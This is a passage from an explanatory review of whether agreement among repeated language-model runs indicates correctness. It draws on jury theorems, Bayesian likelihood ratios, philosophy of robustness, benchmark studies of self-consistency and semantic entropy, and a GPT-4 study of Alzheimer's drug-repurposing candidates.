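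The effective number of votes describes how closely the vote share settles around p. It doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Consider two models that answer yes-or-no questions, both with an average accuracy of 80 percent and an error correlation of 0.0625:

| | Accuracy of a single run | Errors left after unlimited voting |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% on half the questions, 70% on the other half | None |
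| Model B | 82.5% on 16 of every 17 questions, 40% on the remaining one | 1 in 17, or about 6% |

Models A and B both have a maximum of 16 effective votes. Voting eventually corrects all of model A's errors, because its chance of answering correctly is above one half on every question. Voting makes model B's errors permanent on the questions where its chance of answering correctly is below one half.

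Aksu proves the general result for two options. As the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that s is below 1/2 (assuming s is never exactly 1/2). No amount of voting can lower this limit, which is above zero whenever a shared cause makes most of the votes wrong together.

Language models can agree on a wrong answer for many reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists shared training data, biases from alignment training, and cues in the prompt that steer every answer the same way. It uses the term "confabulation consensus" for several agents converging on the same wrong rationale. The paper studies teams of agents, which may differ in some respects, but repeated runs of one model on one prompt share all of these causes.

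Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how shared misleading evidence affects a majority vote among nine voters. If each voter errs independently 20 percent of the time, the majority errs in only 1.96 percent of cases. They then assumed that in 10 percent of cases the voters share misleading evidence, which raises each voter's error rate to 80 percent. The majority's overall error rate rose to 11.57 percent, and adding voters could not bring it below 10 percent.

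With a stronger shared failure, in which each voter errs 90 percent of the time, unanimous verdicts were wrong in 24 percent of cases, about twice the rate for all verdicts. Nine voters who are each right 80 percent of the time will all be right in only 13 percent of cases, so a large part of the unanimity came from shared failures. A recurrence rate near 100 percent is therefore not always better evidence than one of 70 percent.

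Voting can still help when errors are correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved that, under one fairly weak condition, large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The condition is that the voters' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. This seems reasonable for questions with well-documented answers, but it's much less clear for questions at the edge of knowledge, where a model may produce a familiar wrong answer more easily than an unfamiliar right one.

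### What recurrence does to the odds

The jury theorem gives the probability that a vote will find the truth. Someone with a ranked list needs a different number, which is the probability that a hypothesis is true given that it recurred. Bayes' rule provides it:

odds after = odds before × Λ, where Λ = P(recurs | true) / P(recurs | false).

The odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Λ is called the likelihood ratio.

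Suppose 5 percent of the candidates are true, and that half of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones recur often. Among 1,000 candidates, 25 of the 50 true ones and 95 of the 950 false ones would recur often. So 25 of the 120 recurring hypotheses, or about 21 percent, would be true. A recurring hypothesis is then about four times as likely to be true as the average candidate, but it is still probably false.

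Suppose instead that the field has many popular falsehoods, so that 40 percent of the false candidates recur. Then 380 false hypotheses recur alongside the 25 true ones, and only 6 percent of the recurring hypotheses are true. Filtering therefore helps very little, even though every recurrence rate on the list may be as high as before. If false hypotheses recur more often than true ones, Λ is below 1 and recurrence is evidence against a hypothesis.

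These figures are invented. Estimating Λ for real hypotheses would require testing many of them, including some that rarely recur. Λ is easier to estimate on questions with known answers, but the result may not apply to open questions.

Running the filter a second time barely changes the odds. Another 50 runs of the same model with the same prompt will usually produce the same top hypothesis, whether or not it is true, so the second likelihood ratio is close to 1. Aksu proves more generally that no series of checks based on the same evidence can beat the best single decision based on that evidence. By contrast, an independent test with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability from 21 to 57 percent. Once the counts are reasonably stable, money is better spent on such a test than on more runs.

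### When does agreement between methods confirm anything?

Scientists relied on agreement between imperfect methods long before language models existed. They call a result robust if it holds when the method changes. The ecologist Richard Levins gave an influential account of this idea in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every mathematical model of a population contains false simplifications, so any result might come from the simplifications rather than from nature. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result depends relatively little on the details of any one model.

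Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two quite different models implied that a species with a higher intrinsic growth rate has a smaller average population. But in both models, the growth rate also unintentionally controlled how fast an overcrowded population crashes. Adding outside predators to the simpler model could reverse the result. Levins called the theorem fragile and declined to treat it as a biological fact.

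Repeated runs of a language model are a poor match for Levins's method. The method varies the assumptions that might be false, whereas a new random seed mainly varies the wording and how the model reasons from what it has already learned.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt argues that agreement between methods supports a result only if the methods are at least partly independent. He uses the term "illusory robustness" for cases where people wrongly presume this independence. If three independent derivations of a result each have a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 percent. If the derivations instead depend on the same doubtful step, that chance could be as high as 20 percent.

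Wimsatt's procedure also includes finding where a result stops holding and explaining why. A recurrence rate alone doesn't provide this information. For example, the 90 percent rate in Hammad and Sanz's physics test did not show that the missing runs came from an unrecognised Higgs measurement.

The most direct debate about whether agreement counts as evidence is in climate science. Climate models often agree on a prediction, but they omit some of the same processes and idealise others in the same way. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examined several arguments for trusting such agreement and found that none of them gave grounds to infer that an interesting prediction is likely to be true, or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it.

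Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that confirmation needs very little independence. For a hypothesis h and its negation, the likelihood ratio of a whole set of reports is

Λ(all reports) = [S(h) / S(not h)] × the product of the ratios for the individual reports.

If h is true, S(h) measures how much more likely the reports are to occur together than they would be if they were independent. S(not h) is the same measure if h is false. A shared error that explains the agreement makes S(not h) large and lowers the total.

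In Dethier's example, each of ten models is only 1.5 times as likely to indicate a hypothesis h when h is true as when it is false, and h being false explains their agreement five times as well as h being true. The combined evidence still favors h by a factor of 1.5¹⁰ × 0.2, or about 12. That would raise the probability of h from 50 percent to 92 percent, or from 5 percent to 38 percent.

This is a good reply to the claim that correlated evidence is worthless, but it doesn't carry over to repeated runs, because the factor of 0.2 cannot stay fixed as the number of runs grows. With 50 runs in place of ten models, the same calculation would give a likelihood ratio above 100 million, which is absurd for one model answering one prompt. Enough runs show how often the model produces a hypothesis, and after that each new result is almost as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. The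 factor for shared error therefore shrinks about as fast as the product grows.

Dethier's case also rests on the track record of climate models. Scientists have tested these models against observations, and the models' errors tend to be larger where they disagree more. If the models were much more likely to agree on falsehoods than on truths, someone would probably have noticed. A language model that proposes untested hypotheses has no such record.

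Dethier also limits the defence to hypotheses that exclude each other. If every climate model puts a quantity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, every model also puts it between 1 and 5 degrees, so agreement alone cannot favour the narrower range. Likewise, the vague claim that itraconazole works will always recur at least as often as any specific account of how it works, but this is no reason to prefer the vague claim.

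Other philosophers doubt that independence can justify trusting results on which models agree. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that an influential defence of robustness requires a kind of probabilistic independence that models' results cannot have. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that robust models violate this condition and that agreement among models does not prove a result true, but maintains that showing a result to be robust still has some value as evidence. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, add that using different materials, assumptions or theories does not by itself make a robustness argument sound. So even a filter that combines different models needs evidence about how their errors are related.

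In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach outlines an approach that may be more useful for hypothesis filters. It draws on an eliminative view of evidence, in which varied evidence is valuable because it rules out competing explanations. Harris has since argued, in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), that Schupbach's account has limits when the results come from models. Even so, the account suggests asking, before any extra run, which other explanation of the recurrence that run could rule out.

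Sampling again with a new random seed can rule out a lucky draw. Rewording the prompt can rule out the influence of a particular phrase, and removing a background document can show whether the hypothesis came from it. Using a second model can rule out a quirk of the first one's training, if their errors differ enough. But if the published literature is wrong and every model was trained on it, more text from the models will not reveal the mistake, and finding it requires evidence from outside the training text, such as a new experiment.

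## Does agreement between runs track correctness when the answer is known?

Nobody can yet check most of the hypotheses on a ranked list, so researchers have measured the link between agreement and correctness on exam questions, where they can use an answer key to count how often the recurring answer is right. The first results were encouraging, but the link was much weaker in later tests on harder questions.

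### The early results

Wang and colleagues found that voting also improved accuracy on tasks other than grade-school maths. Voting over 40 runs raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B from 85.2 to 88.7 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 35.8 to 48.3 percent on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Larger models tended to gain more. Across six sets of arithmetic problems, voting added 3 to 7 percentage points for a model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 9 to 24 for one with 137 billion.

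These gains are averages over many questions, so they don't show how far to trust a particular answer that most runs agree on. Farquhar and colleagues came closer to addressing that problem with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers to one question scatter across clusters. The simple version uses each cluster's share of the runs. Their main version adds up the model's length-adjusted probabilities for the sampled answers in each cluster, then rescales the cluster totals to sum to 1. The two versions performed about equally well, so a filter that only counts runs probably loses little by ignoring the token probabilities.

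For example, Llama 2 70B gave several different answers when asked what the protein STARD10 does. STARD10 transfers lipids, but the answers included inhibiting a growth pathway, shaping the cell's skeleton, regulating meiosis and breaking down fats. The entropy across the answers was high, which correctly marked them as unreliable.

Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, while entropy computed on the exact wording averaged 0.691. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

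Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for stochastic hallucinations, as when a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. They excluded consistent errors learned from bad training data and systematic failures of reasoning. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* that it covers "one little corner of this space". The test counted every wrong answer, so 0.790 is an average over errors the method can detect and those it can't.

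### The errors that semantic entropy misses

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones. For each wrong answer that a model gave at temperature zero, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. For Llama 3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the inconsistent errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

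The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. Entropy is lowest when all the answers fall into one cluster, so a correct answer can at best tie with a self-consistent error. A correct answer that varies a little in wording or content will look less reliable than the error.

Tan and colleagues compared models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the answer varies between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, where the same wrong answer recurs, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

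### Agreement on hard science questions

Two studies from 2026 used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked each question 50 times and also used problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

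Agreement between runs predicted correctness only weakly in Ding's tests. For each question, Ding compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 means the two rise together perfectly) was between 0.20 and 0.59 in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

The likelihood ratios below, calculated from Ding's figures for GPQA, are for accepting every answer with at least 80 percent agreement. Each ratio is the odds that an accepted answer is right divided by the odds for all answers.

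| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right on those | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, repeated its answers across runs most often, but 48 percent of its answers that passed the agreement threshold were wrong. Passing the threshold raised the chance that an answer was right by only about four percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often and was slightly more accurate on the same questions.

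The course participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with known model versions on 48 questions. Both models got 48 percent right, and average agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1, at 89 percent compared with 82 percent for the other model. A smaller test with ten runs per question gave a similar result for Claude Opus 4.7, which reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. The corresponding error rate for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20 percent.

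Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across all the orders on only 35 percent of the questions. But on 28 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1's runs largely agreed on a wrong answer for every participant who tried them, although a few of those questions may have a faulty answer key.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each question separately. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every GPQA Diamond question 64 times. A vote over 64 runs was less likely to give the right answer than a single run on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

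Voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on most questions, because the losses are small and the gains are large. Suppose the right answer appears in 20 percent of runs and a wrong one in 50 percent. A single run is right a fifth of the time, while a vote over many runs is almost never right, so voting lowers accuracy by about 20 points. If the right answer is the most common, at 45 percent, voting raises accuracy by about 55 points. Voting therefore "backfires" on every question where the right answer turns up sometimes but isn't the most common. The 56.6 percent figure mostly follows from Qwen's vote being wrong on 63 percent of the questions.

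Bahuguna's results by level of agreement are more useful for a filter. When at least 75 percent of runs agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Llama's was right 28.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than its majority answers overall, so the ratio was about 0.9. This is weak evidence that agreement can count against an answer, because Llama reached that level of agreement on only 35 questions and was barely better than guessing on the whole test. But the result suggests that agreement means little when a model knows almost nothing about the subject.

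Strong models can also give the same wrong answer consistently. Bahuguna cites results in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90 percent of financial questions correctly, but 60 percent of their errors stayed the same across at least 80 percent of rewordings. Agreement is a much safer guide to correctness here than with weaker models, but only because these models were rarely wrong.

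### What reasoning does to errors

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests the effect of reasoning with Qwen3, which can turn reasoning on or off in the same trained network. Separate reasoning and ordinary models usually also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The experiment ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems from five question sets eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers.

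Althoubi measured how often a model's wrong answers match each other. If a question has n wrong runs, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], with the sum over all wrong answers a.

Agreement among wrong runs can be measured by an index, the probability that two of them, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 7 and three of eight runs find it. If the five wrong runs answer 12, 12, 15, 20 and 31, the index is 2/20, or 0.1, and the correct answer wins the vote by three to two. If they answer 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, the index is 12/20, or 0.6, and 12 wins by four to three, even though the model is just as accurate as before.

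Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets, by a median of 0.13. The smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH-500, the same model produced 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

If the switch had no effect, all ten comparisons would show a rise about 0.1 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the comparisons come from only two networks and aren't fully independent. The index might also have risen because reasoning leaves fewer errors, mainly on harder problems, where wrong answers might cluster anyway. Althoubi checked this by keeping only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. That left too few problems to use in one comparison, but the index rose in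 the other nine by about as much as before.

But reasoning also made the model right more often, which reduced the number of problems where voting could go wrong. Althoubi defines the "danger zone" as the share of problems on which fewer than half of the runs are correct. Averaged over the ten comparisons, this share fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent with reasoning on. The reduction was much smaller on the graduate science questions, where the smaller model's danger zone fell from 47 to 34 percent.

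The two effects roughly cancel out in the overall benefit of voting. On MATH-500, going from one run to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. This added 1.1 points on average for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors to fix. Within the danger zone, voting gave the right answer less often for reasoning models, as their higher collision index would predict, but there were too few such problems to be sure of the difference.

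Althoubi suggests that this concentration explains why agreement was such a poor guide to correctness in Bahuguna's test. It can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Reasoning seems to make wrong answers cluster more, but they can cluster heavily without it.

### Does it help to give confident runs more weight?

If a model were less confident when wrong, a filter could give those runs less weight. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that weighting runs by probability did no better than plain voting. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight model set-ups and five question sets, using signals that included token probabilities, answer length and a trained probe of the network's internal state. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five did so at the 5 percent level,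 fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56 percent of cases. One signal reversed in the smaller Qwen3 model, where a high probability on the answer itself pointed towards a correct answer with reasoning off and towards an error with reasoning on.

Bahuguna's measurements help to explain the failure. They compare the probability Qwen2.5 gave to the letter it chose with the probability it gave to the next-best letter. Even in runs that disagreed with the majority, the typical odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. The text before the answer apparently determines it, so a dissenting run looks as confident as any other. Across different questions, high confidence went with correctness slightly more often. But a weighted vote depends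 on comparing runs on the same question, and there correct and incorrect runs showed no detectable difference in confidence.

Some uses of confidence may still help. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence runs, and each vote had only eight runs. Bahuguna also notes that Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) found signals that could be used to distinguish right runs from wrong ones on the same question. Still, plain counting is a reasonable default for a hypothesis filter, and high stated confidence is a poor reason to favor a hypothesis over one that recurs more often.

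### Why do wrong runs agree so strongly?

Wrong majorities are often large. On GPQA, when the answer that won a vote among 50 runs of GPT-4.1 was wrong, it had about 87 percent of the votes on average. One possible explanation is that the model tends to give a particular wrong answer to that question, so independent runs often repeat it. Another is that runs in the same batch are correlated for some reason beyond this fixed tendency.

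Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, worked out how much the first explanation can account for. Their data contained several batches of runs for most questions, and the method works as follows:

1. Take a batch in which the most common answer is wrong, and record the share of votes it received.
2. Use the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model is right and which wrong answers it prefers.
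3. Simulate many batches of independent runs with those probabilities, and keep the ones in which a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the average winning share in the simulation by the average winning share in the real data.

A result of 1 means that a fixed preference for certain wrong answers is enough to explain the agreement. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the result was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. But different participants collected the batches with their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have differed between batches. When Zhang and colleagues included such differences in the simulation, the differences more than accounted for the gap on AIME.

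They then ran five open models with one fixed prompt. The result was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and question set, as expected if separate runs of the same prompt are independent. The small excess over 1 came from estimating the preferences from few batches. The open models and GPT-4.1 differed in both family and procedure, so the comparison can't show whether the prompts caused the gap. But it does suggest that runs can agree on a wrong answer without any hidden dependence between them, simply because the model prefers that answer. The decomposition doesn't show where that preference comes from.

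One batch of runs can also reach a consensus that a second batch does not reproduce. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-run batches in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the same question for different groups of participants. The winning answer differed in 40 percent of pairs on GPQA. Even when at least 98 percent of the runs in one batch agreed, the other batch had a different winner 17 percent of the time. Sampling noise is very unlikely to reverse a majority that large, so differences in the prompts are a likely cause. Someone filtering hypotheses would therefore learn more from 50 extra runs with several new wordings than from 50 with the original wording.

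### From exam questions to open hypotheses

Agreement is more informative for an open hypothesis than for an exam question in some respects and less in others. On a question with four options, two wrong runs will match a third of the time even if the model picks among the wrong options at random. A free-form question allows far more wrong answers, so chance matches are rare, and no option can win because of its position. Agreement was more informative on AIME, which is free-form, than on GPQA, which is multiple-choice. In the 20 percent of batches with the highest agreement, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer on AIME was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent overall, a likelihood ratio of about 6.5.

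Unlike most open scientific questions, AIME problems have a single correct answer that a model can reach by calculation. GPQA includes wrong options written to be plausible, and runs could converge on a field's popular but mistaken ideas in much the same way. Low agreement on an exam usually means that most runs are wrong, but on an open question the runs may have found several good answers.

Without an answer key, nobody can calibrate the agreement threshold, and using one from another setting is risky. Althoubi fitted a formula that turned several signals, including agreement, into a probability of being right. A formula fitted to Google's Gemma 3 models gave probabilities that were off by 34 percentage points on average when applied to the Olmo 3 models, compared with 10 points for a formula fitted to Olmo 3 itself. Both sets of models were answering exam questions, and moving from exam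 questions to untested hypotheses is a much larger change than switching models.

If 5 percent of the candidate hypotheses are true, the effect of high recurrence depends heavily on which likelihood ratio we use. The ratio of 1.2 from GPT-4.1 on graduate science questions would raise the probability that a hypothesis is true to about 6 percent. The ratio of 6.5 from GPT-4.1 mini on competition maths would raise it to about 25 percent, and Llama's ratio of 0.9 would lower it slightly. We can't tell from exam results alone which of these ratios, if any, applies to a particular open question.

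## Does frequency track plausibility for hypotheses that are still untested?

No one yet knows whether open hypotheses are true, so researchers have to test them. Ideally, they would count how often a model proposes each of several hundred hypotheses, then test frequent and rare ones in the same way. The closest studies each do only part of this.

### Ten lists of drugs for Alzheimer's disease

In *Leveraging generative AI to prioritize drug repurposing candidates for Alzheimer's disease*, Yan, Grabowska and colleagues (2024) used frequency to choose which hypotheses to test. In May 2023 they asked GPT-4 for the 20 most promising drugs to repurpose for Alzheimer's disease, then asked it to check and correct its list. They repeated this ten times in separate conversations. If GPT-4 returned placeholders such as "Drug A", they abandoned the conversation and started another.

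The ten lists named 59 different drugs. The team confirmed that at least one publication discussed each of them in connection with Alzheimer's, and took the ten most frequent forward for testing. These had appeared in seven to ten of the lists:

- metformin and pioglitazone, for diabetes
- losartan and candesartan, for high blood pressure
- simvastatin, for high cholesterol
- minocycline, an antibiotic
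- lithium, for bipolar disorder
- rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system
- bexarotene and nilotinib, for cancer

Ten lists are too few to place the cut-off precisely. For a drug that appears in seven of the ten, the 95 percent interval for the recurrence rate is 40 to 89 percent, so another ten conversations could easily have produced a somewhat different set of drugs.

The test used electronic health records from two sources: Vanderbilt University Medical Center, with over three million patient records, and All of Us, a US research programme with over 235,000 participants at the time. For each drug, Yan and colleagues did the following:

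1. They started the clock at age 65 and counted people as exposed if their records showed the drug by then. They excluded anyone who first took it later.
2. They excluded people who already had Alzheimer's, and people with other forms of dementia.
3. They matched exposed people with similar people who had never taken the drug. The matching used sex, race, the length of the record after 65 and, where possible, the disease that the drug mainly treats.
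4. They followed everyone until an Alzheimer's diagnosis, the last entry in the record or ten years, whichever came first.

They then estimated a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses among people who took the drug divided by the rate among people who did not. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. Three drugs had pooled ratios below 1 that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level:

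| Drug | Pooled hazard ratio | 95% interval | p-value | Direction in each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 0.67 | 0.55–0.81 | 0.00006 | Below 1 in both |
| Losartan | 0.76 | 0.60–0.95 | 0.017 | Below 1 at Vanderbilt, above 1 in All of Us |
| Simvastatin | 0.84 | 0.73–0.98 | 0.024 | Below 1 in both |

The team could not assess bexarotene or nilotinib, because both datasets had fewer than five Alzheimer's cases to analyse for each drug. Four more drugs had too few cases in All of Us. One of these, minocycline, had a ratio of 0.34 at Vanderbilt, with a wide interval of 0.13 to 0.89. So only four of the ten drugs had results from both datasets: the three in the table and pioglitazone, whose apparent benefit could be due to chance.

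### What do three successes out of ten show?

Three of the ten frequently proposed drugs passed, but we can't tell whether frequency helped, because Yan and colleagues tested none of the other 49. If three in ten of those would also have passed, frequency was useless as a guide.

The study also can't show that frequency tracks plausibility. The only plausibility check that covered all 59 drugs was whether a publication had discussed each one for Alzheimer's, and the rarely proposed drugs did as well on that check as the frequently proposed ones.

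Also, only one of the three successes, metformin, remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. If no drug works and the tests are independent, ten tests at the 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of giving at least one false positive. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005 here. Losartan and simvastatin miss that threshold, and they would still miss the looser threshold of 0.0125 that comes from counting only the four drugs with pooled results.

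Losartan's results are also inconsistent across the two datasets. The ratio was 0.73 at Vanderbilt, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.92, but above 1 in All of Us, though not significantly. The pooling method assumes that the effect is the same in both datasets and gives more weight to the more precise estimate. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest that the larger Vanderbilt sample may have largely determined the pooled result.

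The hypotheses that GPT-4 proposed also differed from the ones that the records could test. The prompt asked for drugs to treat Alzheimer's disease, but the analysis measured whether people who had taken a drug by 65 were less likely to develop the disease. A drug could prevent the disease without helping people who already have it, or help them without preventing it.

### Does frequency measure popularity?

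Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the drugs GPT-4 suggested most often were ones the literature often mentions together with Alzheimer's, not new ideas. They list reliance on frequency as the study's first limitation, because the number of times a drug appears "may not be directly related to its promise in treating disease".

Frequency could correlate with truth because of popularity, even if the model cannot tell true hypotheses from false ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 well-studied drugs work, and 10 of 100 little-studied ones. A model proposes 80 of the well-studied drugs and 20 of the others often, and the rest rarely, regardless of whether they work. Of the 100 drugs it proposes often, 24 + 2 = 26 work. Of the 100 it proposes rarely, 6 + 8 = 14 work. The frequent drugs are almost twice as likely to work, but among equally well-studied drugs, frequency does not predict which ones work.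 Picking the 100 most studied drugs without the model would do better, with 30 successes.

Popularity is some evidence for an idea, since researchers tend to write more about ideas that have some support. But a filter that only measures popularity adds little to a literature search, and it will favour fashionable ideas whether or not they are well supported.

In this study, a drug's popularity could also have affected the test itself. Doctors prescribe metformin, losartan and simvastatin to very large numbers of people. Widely used drugs generate more papers, which makes a model more likely to name them. They also generate more patient records, which make a real effect (or a small bias) easier to detect. The two drugs that could not be assessed are specialised cancer treatments. Even if Yan and colleagues had tested the rarely suggested drugs, the frequently suggested ones might have produced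 more significant results simply because more people take them.

Hazra and Anandaram (2026) make a broader criticism in their September review, *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*. They argue that a computational ranking does not by itself establish that a treatment is plausible, and that a candidate also needs evidence about how the drug would work, whether a safe dose would reach the relevant target, and what harm it might do to the new patients. Their evidence table includes a study that matches this one, which combined generative AI with two sets of health records. They note that the study has an incomplete mechanism, no systematic safety assessment, residual confounding, and no confirmation that the drugs cause the lower risk.

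Residual confounding means that people who took a drug may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. Yan and colleagues report that the metformin and simvastatin groups remained unbalanced in record length and related diseases. They think this probably made the drugs look less effective than they are. They also lacked consistent data on social circumstances, which affect Alzheimer's risk and could bias the result either way.

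### What has happened to metformin since?

Randomised trials avoid most of this confounding, and one now offers some support for metformin. *Metformin and Dementia Risk* (Aiken, 2026) summarises a follow-up of the Diabetes Prevention Program, which randomly assigned adults at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a placebo or a lifestyle programme between 1996 and 1999. Researchers assessed 1,483 of them 22 to 24 years later, at a median age of 74. The risk of dementia was 60 to 62 percent lower in the metformin group than in the other two.

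Aiken's conclusion that metformin prevents dementia in people with pre-diabetes is too strong. There were few dementia cases, the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, and nobody tested the participants' cognition at the start. Many participants also changed treatment over the decades, which would normally shrink a real effect, although the original metformin group still took the drug for about 15 years, compared with under five in the other groups. The result is better evidence than the health records, but it comes from a secondary analysis and covers dementia in general.

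Two other trials test metformin in people who already have symptoms. *Metformin in Alzheimer's Dementia Prevention*, a page from the Virginia medical school EVMS, describes an 18-month comparison of metformin with a placebo in 326 overweight people with mild cognitive impairment but no diabetes. BiotechHunter's entry for the trial, under the same title, lists completion dates of April 2026 for the main measurements and April 2027 for the whole study. In November 2026, Dementia Community reported in *Trial testing the effectiveness of treatments for Alzheimer’s disease seeking participants* that the British trial AD-SMART was recruiting. It will test metformin and atomoxetine, an ADHD drug that was not among GPT-4's ten most frequent suggestions.

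If metformin turns out to work, that will be weak evidence that frequency tracks plausibility. The 326-person trial began in March 2021, before GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so researchers had already judged metformin worth the expense of testing. A success would show that the model repeated a good idea from the literature.

A later thesis from Vanderbilt, *Integrative Computational Approaches to Drug Repurposing for Alzheimer’s Disease*, supplemented language models with analyses of gene expression and genetic variation. It recommends randomised trials of metformin, losartan, simvastatin and aspirin. Aspirin was not among GPT-4's ten most frequent suggestions either.

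### Hypotheses that a table can check

Testing a drug takes years. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) instead asked models for hypotheses about two published tables of machine-learning results, so that a program could check every hypothesis immediately. They wrote down their predictions before running each stage of the study.

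One table, NAS-Bench-201, gives the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks. Each network has six connections, each carrying one of five operations. Each hypothesis is that changing one connection helps more, or less, when a certain connection carries a certain operation. It counts as true if the difference is in the predicted direction and is at least 2 percentage points on all three image datasets. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 (11 percent) are true. The other table, HPOBench, covers 30,000 settings of a simpler network and allows 296 hypotheses, of which 41 are true.

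In 24 runs on NAS-Bench-201, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten hypotheses directly in each run, and 79 percent were true. In another 24 runs, it drafted 30 hypotheses, and a separate call selected ten, with instructions to keep those that Sonnet thought at least 55 percent likely but expected other models to rate below 50 percent. Of those selected, 83 percent were true. In a later batch of direct runs, 74 percent were true.

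Telling the second call to keep the ten most likely hypotheses gave almost the same result, 82 percent. The two selection rules differed mainly in which true hypotheses they kept. Yang and Shi asked two other Claude models to rate every possible hypothesis, and adjusted the ratings to match how often such hypotheses are true. Relative to what these ratings predicted, the unusual rule produced 1.77 more true hypotheses per run than direct generation did. The 90 percent interval, which accounts for the same hypotheses recurring across runs, is 0.38 to 3.30. They confirmed the gain with only one model on one table, and found no gain when they applied the rule to hypotheses that GPT-6 Astra had proposed about HPOBench.

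None of these methods selected hypotheses by counting votes, but Yang and Shi report how many different hypotheses each set of runs contained, how many of those were true, and the overall share of true hypotheses. The averages below are calculated from these figures and show how often true and false hypotheses recurred.

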